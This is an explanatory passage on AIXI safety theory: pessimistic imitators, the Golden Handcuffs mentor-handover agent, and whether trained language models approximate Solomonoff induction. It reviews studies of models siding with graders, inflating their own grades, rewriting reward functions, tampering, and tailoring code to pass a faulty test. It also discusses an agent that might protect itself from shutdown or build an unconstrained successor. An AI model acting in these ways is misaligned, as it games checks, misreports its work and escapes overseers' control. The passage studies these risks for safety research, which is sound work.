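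Their remedy is to change the imitator. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, give each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the person gives it. Suppose two models remain:

| Action | First model | Second model | Imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweep | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Stack boxes | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Burn boxes | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 0.8, and with the remaining probability of 0.2, the imitator asks the person what to do. As long as the true model counts as plausible, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person would. An agent that stays within a budget of the imitator therefore stays within the same budget of the person. When it snows, the true model gives seizing the reward channel a probability of zero, so the imitator does too.

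The designer has to choose how improbable a model can be before the imitator ignores it. This cut-off must lie well below the initial weight of the person's true policy, which the designer can only estimate. In a simulated travel agency, an imitator with about half a million possible models of a staff member recommended restaurants to clients who would leave if the choices clearly stopped matching their tastes. It asked for help about 487 times per run, on roughly 4% of the recommendations, and no client left in 20 runs.

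The agent asks for help less often over time, but at first asking may be the only policy within the budget. Nobody has a practical approximation of this imitator for large models. Staying close to a person also limits how far the agent can surpass people, even where surpassing them would be harmless.

### Giving the agent more to lose

Ebtekar and Cohen's Golden Handcuffs agent maximises ordinary expected reward, without planning for the worst case or imitating anyone. Its caution comes from its beliefs about what rewards are possible. The real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's hypotheses also allow rewards as low as $-L$, where $L$ is a large number that the designer chooses. The agent learns to expect rewards near the top of this range, so its possible losses are much larger than its possible gains. Setting $L=100$ has the same effect as rescaling the real rewards to fit in the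 top 1% of a scale from 0 to 1.

Measure value as a discounted average, so that a reward of 1 for ever is worth 1. Suppose the agent expects 0.95 if it carries on as usual. A new scheme promises 1 but has a probability $p$ of leading to lasting disaster, with a value of $D$. The scheme is worth trying if

$$(1-p)\times 1+p\,D>0.95,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p<\frac{0.05}{1-D}.$$

If disaster means 0, the agent accepts any risk below 5%. If it means −100, the limit is about 0.05%.

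A mentor takes control in two situations:

- When the expected value of the agent's best plan falls to −1 or below, a mentor chooses the next action. With $L=100$, this happens when even the best plan carries a risk of lasting disaster of about 2%.
- At random moments, a mentor takes over for a longer stretch. In the version that Ebtekar and Cohen analyse, this happens with probability $t^{-1/3}$ at step $t$ and lasts $\ln t/(6(1-\gamma))$ steps, where γ is the discount factor.

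The random stretches of mentor control let the agent discover what its mentors can achieve. It needs these stretches because it avoids most experiments of its own. They gradually become rare. With γ = 0.95, mentors are in control about 70% of the time around step 1,000, a third of the time around step one million, and 6% of the time around step one billion.

### Novelty as a short rule

An agent that has never received a reward of −100 can still expect one because of its universal prior. For any rule that reads the history as it unfolds and halts at some moment, the prior includes the hypothesis that the world will carry on as before until the rule halts, and that every reward after that will be $-L$. If the rule halts for the first time now, nothing in the past counts against this hypothesis. Hypotheses with shorter rules get more weight, so the agent considers the penalty more likely when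 a short rule halts.

Ebtekar and Cohen therefore measure how novel a moment is by its stopping complexity, the length of the shortest rule that halts exactly then. "Halt when the furnace first passes 1,500 degrees" is short, so that moment is novel. An ordinary moment has nothing to distinguish it, so a rule may have to count steps to find it, and the number 4,812,307 alone takes 23 bits to write. Oddly, a moment can also count as novel just because its step number is simple, such as $2^{40}$.

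Let $K(E)$ be the length of the shortest program that can tell from the history whether $E$ has just occurred. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if

$$L\ \ge\ 2^{K(E)+C},$$

where $C$ is a constant, the agent's own optimising policy never causes $E$ before a mentor has. As with the pessimistic agent, nobody has to write $E$ down. The guarantee doesn't depend on how much weight the agent gives the true environment, either, which is an advantage over the 2020 theorem.

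Each extra bit of description doubles the $L$ that the designer needs. Covering every event that has a 100-bit description takes an $L$ of at least $10^{30}$, before allowing for $C$. An $L$ of 100, the value used above, would cover descriptions of at most six bits, even if $C$ were zero.

A harm with a long description may still be covered if something simple must happen first. For example, if the agent has never left its room and must leave to seize the keyboard, a short rule identifies the moment it would leave. But there may be no such moment if the agent reduces a safety margin a little each day using familiar actions.

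The protection weakens once a mentor has caused $E$, because a rule for the next occurrence then has to include a count, which makes it longer. With an $L$ that is 1,000 times the minimum, the theorem guarantees that mentors are responsible for the first 36 occurrences, but it doesn't cover the 37th.

### What the caution costs

Ebtekar and Cohen's second theorem concerns the agent's regret, which is how far it falls short of its best mentor, comparing what each could achieve from the agent's current position. Over $T$ steps, the number of steps on which regret exceeds a small margin grows on the order of $T^{2/3}$, or very slightly faster. When $T$ grows a thousandfold, this number grows about a hundredfold, so the agent falls behind by more than the margin on a shrinking share of steps. The guarantee for the 2020 agent gave no such rate and compared the agent with only one mentor.

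There is also a limit on how often the agent hands over control for safety. Over its whole life, the expected number of such steps is at most

$$\frac{L}{1-\gamma}\,\ln\frac{1}{w(\mu)}.$$

For $L=100$, γ = 0.95 and an environment that takes 1,000 bits to describe, this comes to about 1.4 million steps. For $L=2^{100}$, it is about $10^{34}$.

The regret bound worsens more, because its main term grows with the square of $L$. With the same figures, $L=100$ and a single mentor, that term is about 29 million times $T^{2/3}$. The bound is on the sum of the squared shortfalls, which can't exceed $T$, so it guarantees nothing until $T$ reaches about $2\times10^{22}$. An $L$ large enough to cover interesting harms therefore makes the performance guarantee empty for any realistic lifetime. The agent may do far better than the bound, and Ebtekar and Cohen say that experiments are needed to find out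 whether a useful balance exists.

The constant $C$ adds to the difficulty, since underestimating it by 20 bits makes the necessary $L$ a million times larger. In the discussion under the forum post *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety*, its author hopes to carry over to real systems only guarantees that still hold when constant factors change. This guarantee does so only if the designer can accept setting $L$ much higher than seems necessary.

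### Depending on mentors

The safety theorem doesn't rule out catastrophes caused by a mentor, so safety depends on the mentors. They also have to act safely in situations they didn't create. Someone who is careful when working alone may not know what to do if they take over halfway through pouring molten metal. Ebtekar and Cohen say researchers need to study how feasible it is for mentors to take over safely.

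The agent doesn't distinguish good novelties from bad ones. Making the first diamond larger than a fist would be a simple unprecedented event, so with a large enough $L$ only a mentor can do it. If no mentor can, the agent will never make a diamond that large. More capable or adventurous mentors would help, if someone can establish that they are safe.

Ebtekar and Cohen compare their override with a shutdown button that the agent plans around as if it didn't work. Such an agent has no reason to guard the button, but it may learn that its operators expect the button to work and would scrap the agent after a shutdown. It might then look for ways to protect itself. The Golden Handcuffs agent also plans as if it would never give up control, but its own estimate of value triggers the handover. Ebtekar and Cohen expect this to be more robust, since a mentor can take over when something unforeseen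 goes wrong and redirect the agent or shut it down.

However, the agent might already have built a successor without the same limits, and a mentor who takes control of the original may be unable to stop the successor. The theorem rules this out only if a short enough rule identifies the building of the successor, or some new step towards it.

Like AIXI, the agent is uncomputable. The 2020 paper shows how to restrict the hypotheses to events a program can check quickly, but the resulting algorithm is still very slow. An approximation could miss the hypotheses that make the agent cautious. If it drops the hypothesis that predicts disaster when the furnace first passes 1,500 degrees, the agent has no reason to keep the furnace below that temperature.

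## Testing whether the theory applies to trained AI systems

AIXI's definition specifies its prior, planning rule and goal. A neural network's developers instead choose an architecture, data and a training signal, and the network acquires its predictions and goals through training. Results about AIXI would carry over only if the network predicted roughly as a universal prior does, treated reward as its goal, and acted on that goal when it had access to the process that delivers the reward.

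### How training could produce a universal predictor

A large language model first learns to predict the next piece of text. The less probability it gave to what came next, the more training penalises it, and this penalty alone can teach a network to behave as if it used Bayes' rule. Suppose half the training sequences come from a fair coin and half from a two-headed one. Of the sequences that begin with three heads, eight in nine come from the two-headed coin. The network therefore minimises its penalty by assigning another head a probability of 17/18, the same as Bayes' rule gives.

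Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, replaced the coins with random programs. If a network trains on the outputs of programs drawn from the universal prior, its best possible predictions are Solomonoff's. In practice, they had to stop each program after 1,000 steps and limit its output to 256 symbols. Larger networks predicted better, and every architecture beat a rough benchmark calculated from the generating programs, which the networks never saw.

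Grau-Moya and colleagues also trained networks on data from random context trees, for which the ideal predictor is computable, and the largest transformers matched it. Transformers are the type of network behind today's language models. But these transformers did badly on sequences four times as long as the ones they had trained on. Training on random programs helped them only slightly with other tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings. The researchers say they cannot guarantee that their networks imitate the universality of Solomonoff induction. According to *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, later researchers have extended the approach by evolving the program generator alongside the network.

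Language models train mainly on human text, so the argument applies to them only if they favour short programs for some other reason. *Understanding Generalization* offers one possible reason, citing a proof that a disproportionately large share of a wide network's possible parameter settings compute the same function as some much narrower network. A random setting that fits the data is therefore more likely to be a simple one. According to the paper, nobody knows whether this preference extends to all short programs, or what it means for practical training methods.

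*Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) proves a more direct link. Developers often add a penalty for large weights, and the theorem shows that the network with the lowest penalised loss compresses its data about as well as the best short program could. This holds in the limit of increasingly complex tasks and with a correctly scaled penalty, but ordinary training may not find that network. *From SLT to AIT* derives an error bound that holds even for data unlike the training data, but it assumes Bayesian learning over networks, which is not how developers train them.

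Genewein and colleagues describe training on internet text as an approximation of universal compression that improves with scale. They consider the theoretical arguments for pushing today's methods towards superintelligence incomplete and inconclusive, and they leave open how far later training or added planning software supplies the planning half of AIXI.

### Language models against an exact standard

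*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) points out that good prediction doesn't establish that a model weighs hypotheses by program length. Testing for that requires knowing the right probabilities. In *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference*, Ozelim and Zenil (2026) calculated them for a tiny computer with five instructions. They ran all 86 million valid programs of up to 13 instructions and gave shorter programs more weight. From this they worked out exactly how probable each answer should be, given a few examples of a hidden program's behaviour.

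The models answered up to 92% of the questions correctly. But in 45 of the 46 set-ups that revealed the models' probabilities, these were further from the exact probabilities than those produced by picking each symbol at random from 0, 1 and "end". Larger models answered more questions correctly, but their probabilities were no closer to the exact ones.

Ozelim and Zenil warn against calling this irrational. The prompt stated that one fixed program had produced the examples, but it didn't specify the computer or the prior, and a model trained on internet text may reasonably assign higher probability to different programs. On the view in *Understanding Generalization*, such a model does induction from its own "information vantage point", where a program counts as short if the model's existing knowledge makes it easy to specify.

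A different prior can explain only a limited loss, though. A Bayesian who gives the true program a prior weight of $w$ loses at most $\log_2(1/w)$ bits in total while predicting that program's output. On 86.7% of about 24,000 sequences, the models had already lost more than 10 bits. If they were Bayesians of this kind, their priors would have given the true program a weight below about one in a thousand. The sequences are too short to rule this out.

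### Where an approximation fails

How much this matters depends on which result one wants to apply to trained systems. Cohen's argument about reward assumes only that the agent considers the proximal hypothesis and doesn't treat it as nearly impossible. A system can meet that condition without assigning the same probabilities as AIXI.

The guarantees for cautious agents need much more, since they depend on hypotheses about rare disasters. Li and Teng show with a simple construction why an approximation is least reliable in rare cases. Suppose the ideal predictor gives some opening sequence a probability of one in a million. A network could match the ideal everywhere else but, after that opening, give both values equal probability for each of the next 10,000 binary symbols. Its average loss per training sequence would rise by at most 0.01 bits, which developers would hardly notice. But if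 the world starts with that opening and then follows a fixed pattern, these predictions add 5,000 to the total squared error.

Li and Teng also prove that if every kind of task is at most $C$ times as common in use as in training, the error from approximation grows at most in proportion to $C$. Developers can therefore limit this error by adding artificial examples of rare kinds of task to the training data, but they have to know which kinds to add.

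### Whether reward becomes the goal

An agent needs a goal even if it predicts perfectly. A commenter under *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety* objects that AIXI theory leaves out inner alignment, the problem of getting a trained system to adopt the intended goal, because the theory assumes that the designer can give the agent any utility function.

Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* explains why training a network with reward might not make it want reward. In a simple form of reinforcement learning, a response that earns 0.9 when the recent average is 0.6 becomes more likely, and one that earns 0.3 becomes less likely. The reward determines how much the network's weights change. The network doesn't have to represent reward, and the procedure doesn't require it to want reward. If an inspector rewards a network for making diamonds, several outcomes would earn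 the same reward in training. The network might end up wanting diamonds, the inspector's approval, or a high number in the reward channel, or it might just acquire habits that produce diamonds.

Wyeth, who wrote *The AIXI perspective*, replies in the comments. Today's models do not receive rewards while they work, but Wyeth expects developers to run them on tasks lasting weeks and update them throughout. A competent system could then probably tell from the updates how well it was doing, or developers might show it the rewards, so its situation would look much like AIXI's.

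That leaves the possibility that a system trained to seek reward will end up pursuing something else. Wyeth considers several ways this could happen:

- The link between reward and updates may change once training ends.
- The system may reflect on itself and stop caring about reward.
- The system may have wanted a stand-in for reward all along, and the stand-in may come apart from reward when circumstances change, for example when the year changes.

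Wyeth now takes the last two less seriously. Neural networks are a worry only because they generalise well, and Wyeth asks why a change of date should break a system's goal but not its abilities.

A system that predicts badly in the new year will fail at its tasks, whereas a system whose goal has changed can remain competent. A preference for simplicity counts against a goal that includes a date, because the date takes extra bits. But that preference doesn't help choose between "get reward", "satisfy the grader" and "do what the user asked", because all three are simple and training may never have separated them. Wyeth admits to still being confused about the problem and does not suggest ignoring it.

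Wyeth also sees the false beliefs about reward that a bad prior can cause as a rough counterpart within the theory. The obedient sweeper has the right goal, but an observer might well conclude that it wanted clean floors.

### Grader or user

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) distinguishes some goals that ordinary training does not. The researchers trained models on synthetic documents that changed their beliefs about what the grader rewards, so that the grader's preferences conflicted with those of users or developers. They then counted how often the models followed each set of preferences.

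They applied this to intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3, saved during a reinforcement learning run that targeted capabilities and included no safety training. These versions often sided with the grader on coding and alignment tasks, and did so more as training progressed. The researchers also tested gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model. The average shift in behaviour towards the grader was 33% for the ordinary model and 86% for a version trained to exploit flaws in its rewards.

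This experiment is the most direct evidence so far against the strong claim that reward training doesn't produce reward-seeking. It doesn't refute Turner's weaker point, since the models sided with the grader often but not always, and their training left out the steps developers add to prevent reward-seeking. It also doesn't test the distinction Cohen's argument depends on, because a model that wants to please the grader might have no interest in seizing the computer that records the grade.

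### Models that control their own reward

That requires experiments in which the model can influence the reward process itself. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* tested two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. In each of 500 rounds, a model did a task and then graded its own answer. In one condition this grade was the reward, which gave the model complete control over it. In another, the model still graded itself, but an outside measure of quality set the reward.

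The effect was largest for Llama on one-sentence news summaries. When Llama was rewarded with its own grade, the reward rose to about 0.95 while measured quality stayed near 0.05. Models rewarded by the outside measure reached a quality of about 0.20. The gap between grade and quality was 0.92 when the grade set the reward and 0.55 when it didn't, so overconfidence explains more than half of the gap and control over the reward explains the rest. Mistral also inflated its grades, but still got 75% of its arithmetic right.

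This is a very easy form of tampering with the reward process. The researchers gave the models control of their own grades, so the models didn't have to find a weakness or plan an attack. The result also doesn't show that the models wanted reward. Whenever a model happened to give itself a high grade, training made high grades more likely, which Turner's and Wyeth's accounts both predict.

The small agents in *Satisfied, Not Solving* also tampered. In the latest round of experiments, all 80 agents that could tamper did so. In one group of 20, only one agent solved its task, while all 20 agents in a matching group that couldn't tamper solved theirs. The optimal policy would have tampered only once or twice on the way to the goal, so we have no reason to expect a trained system to be safer because it is imperfect.

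Neither study required an agent to discover how to tamper in an unfamiliar environment. The closest case is a 2024 experiment by Denison and colleagues, reviewed in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026). They trained language models on a series of environments that were progressively easier to exploit. In a new environment, some models rewrote their own reward function without having been trained to. This happened less than 1% of the time, but neither retraining the models not to game their tasks nor training them to be harmless eliminated it. The review finds this striking but cautions that such a series of environments may not arise naturally. It rates the overall evidence on reward hacking as a weak positive signal.

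### Cheating without touching the reward

Far more experiments study agents that exploit a badly specified task without tampering with the reward process. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) revisits the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small test environments, with language model agents. It finds that reinforcement learning does not correct their failures, and attributes this to using proxy objectives with capable models.

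The largest such study, *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), comprises 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents received programming problems in which one test was faulty. Correct code failed that test, and agents could pass it only by tailoring their code to it, which the instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. Some agents worked in teams that shared a record of what each member had submitted and whether the system had accepted it.

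| Situation | Share of agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| In a team, with an empty record and a note that code passing the tests is accepted | 33% |
| In a team, with only honest work in the record | 4% |
| In a team, with a teammate's accepted cheat in the record | 94% |
| After an AI reviewer had judged a teammate's cheat, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

The note about acceptance greatly increased cheating. Of 68 agents working alone with the note, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents without it. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat also cheated more often on a new problem with an empty record (70% against 32%).

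The agents wrote code that satisfied the test without altering the test or the record, so this was not reward tampering. They also gained nothing in AIXI's sense, because their weights were fixed and they received no reward. At most, the experiments show a disposition to pass checks, which may have come from earlier training.

The results only partly fit a reward-seeking agent. Such an agent would learn from the record what earns acceptance, much as AIXI learns what earns reward, and would copy accepted cheats. It would have less reason to copy rejected ones, yet about a third of the agents copied cheats that the reviewer had rejected. Vaid thinks that agents treat the label "accepted" as permission, but that they may also copy a method from the record whatever its label.

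Models also differ. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that another team found an earlier Claude model copying teammates' cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so the ranking may depend on the setting. Developers use reinforcement learning on both families of models, so training with reward doesn't by itself determine whether a model will cheat.

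### AIXI Labs

AIXI Labs, which announced its launch in July 2026, intends to connect this kind of experiment with the theory. Its core team is Wyeth, Hutter and Ebtekar. It believes that agents which keep learning from reward over long periods converge towards some version of AIXI as they grow more powerful, though it says this claim needs to be made more rigorous. Wyeth takes the more modest position that AIXI is the smallest model that captures the problem of aligning a superintelligence.

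The argument for that position depends on traps, which are situations an agent can't recover from. Textbook reinforcement learning assumes that an agent can recover from any mistake, so it can't describe an agent that permanently ruins the process that teaches it. AIXI's hypotheses include worlds with traps. A smaller model might include them too, but it would also have to describe how a very general learner guesses where the traps are before falling into one.

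The plan is to develop cautious variants of AIXI, move their safeguards to agents built on language models, and test whether they work there. *The AIXI perspective* suggests that training only on short-term feedback could stand in for making an agent care only about the current episode. It also suggests that a detector for unfamiliar inputs, perhaps based on disagreement among several models, could stand in for pessimism about unknown events.

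Wyeth acknowledges an obstacle to applying the theory to trained systems. A model trained only to predict text outputs its probabilities directly, but reinforcement learning turns it into a policy that doesn't reveal any explicit planning. The Golden Handcuffs agent calls a mentor when its estimate of future value falls too low. A language model agent has no such estimate, so its developers would have to build one they can trust.

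The experiments have barely begun. AIXI Labs has advertised for a researcher to help build its empirical work "essentially from scratch". Its results since the launch are theoretical. *Understanding Generalization*, by Ebtekar, Hutter and Danica Sutherland, proves that a predictor can substantially outperform Solomonoff induction from a given vantage point only if its code contains extra information about the data. That makes Solomonoff induction a strong ideal, but it doesn't show that any network comes close to it. In August, Wyeth posted an algorithm for mixing computable probability measures, a step towards approximating the universal prior.

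### Does episodic training solve a different problem?

The commenter who proposed treating reward as a message distinguishes two claims in the AIXI Labs announcement. The commenter finds it plausible that researchers can define a series of agents that converges to something like AIXI, but sees little reason to believe that the systems companies actually build, with the methods they use, will converge to it.

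The commenter reasons that rewards do convey what developers want under today's methods, which use short episodes, a fairly secure reward channel and earlier training on a huge shared body of text. A grader can judge a short episode fairly easily, and training on this text makes it easier to predict how the model will generalise.

In theory, short episodes weaken a planner's motive to seize its reward channel, because it gains less from doing so when fewer steps remain. But this applies only to a system that plans to tamper. In the self-grading experiment, each update depended on the reward from a single round, and the models still learned to inflate their grades because training reinforced whatever had earned reward in earlier rounds. Short episodes would not have prevented this. Removing the model's control over its grade eliminated the extra inflation, which suggests that securing the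 reward channel matters more than keeping episodes short.

The o3 results are also a problem for the commenter's view. If rewards conveyed what developers wanted, more training should not have made the model side with the grader against them more often. However, o3 is a language model trained with reinforcement learning, and it took an artificial conflict between grader and user to reveal this behaviour, so the reward signal may still work well enough in ordinary use.

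The commenter also describes a demonstration that would be more convincing. Researchers would start with something like today's systems and build a series of agents, each better than the last at working out and serving what a person wants. If a later agent suddenly began to ignore the person's signals, as AIXI does, the worry would apply to the kind of system companies have reason to build.
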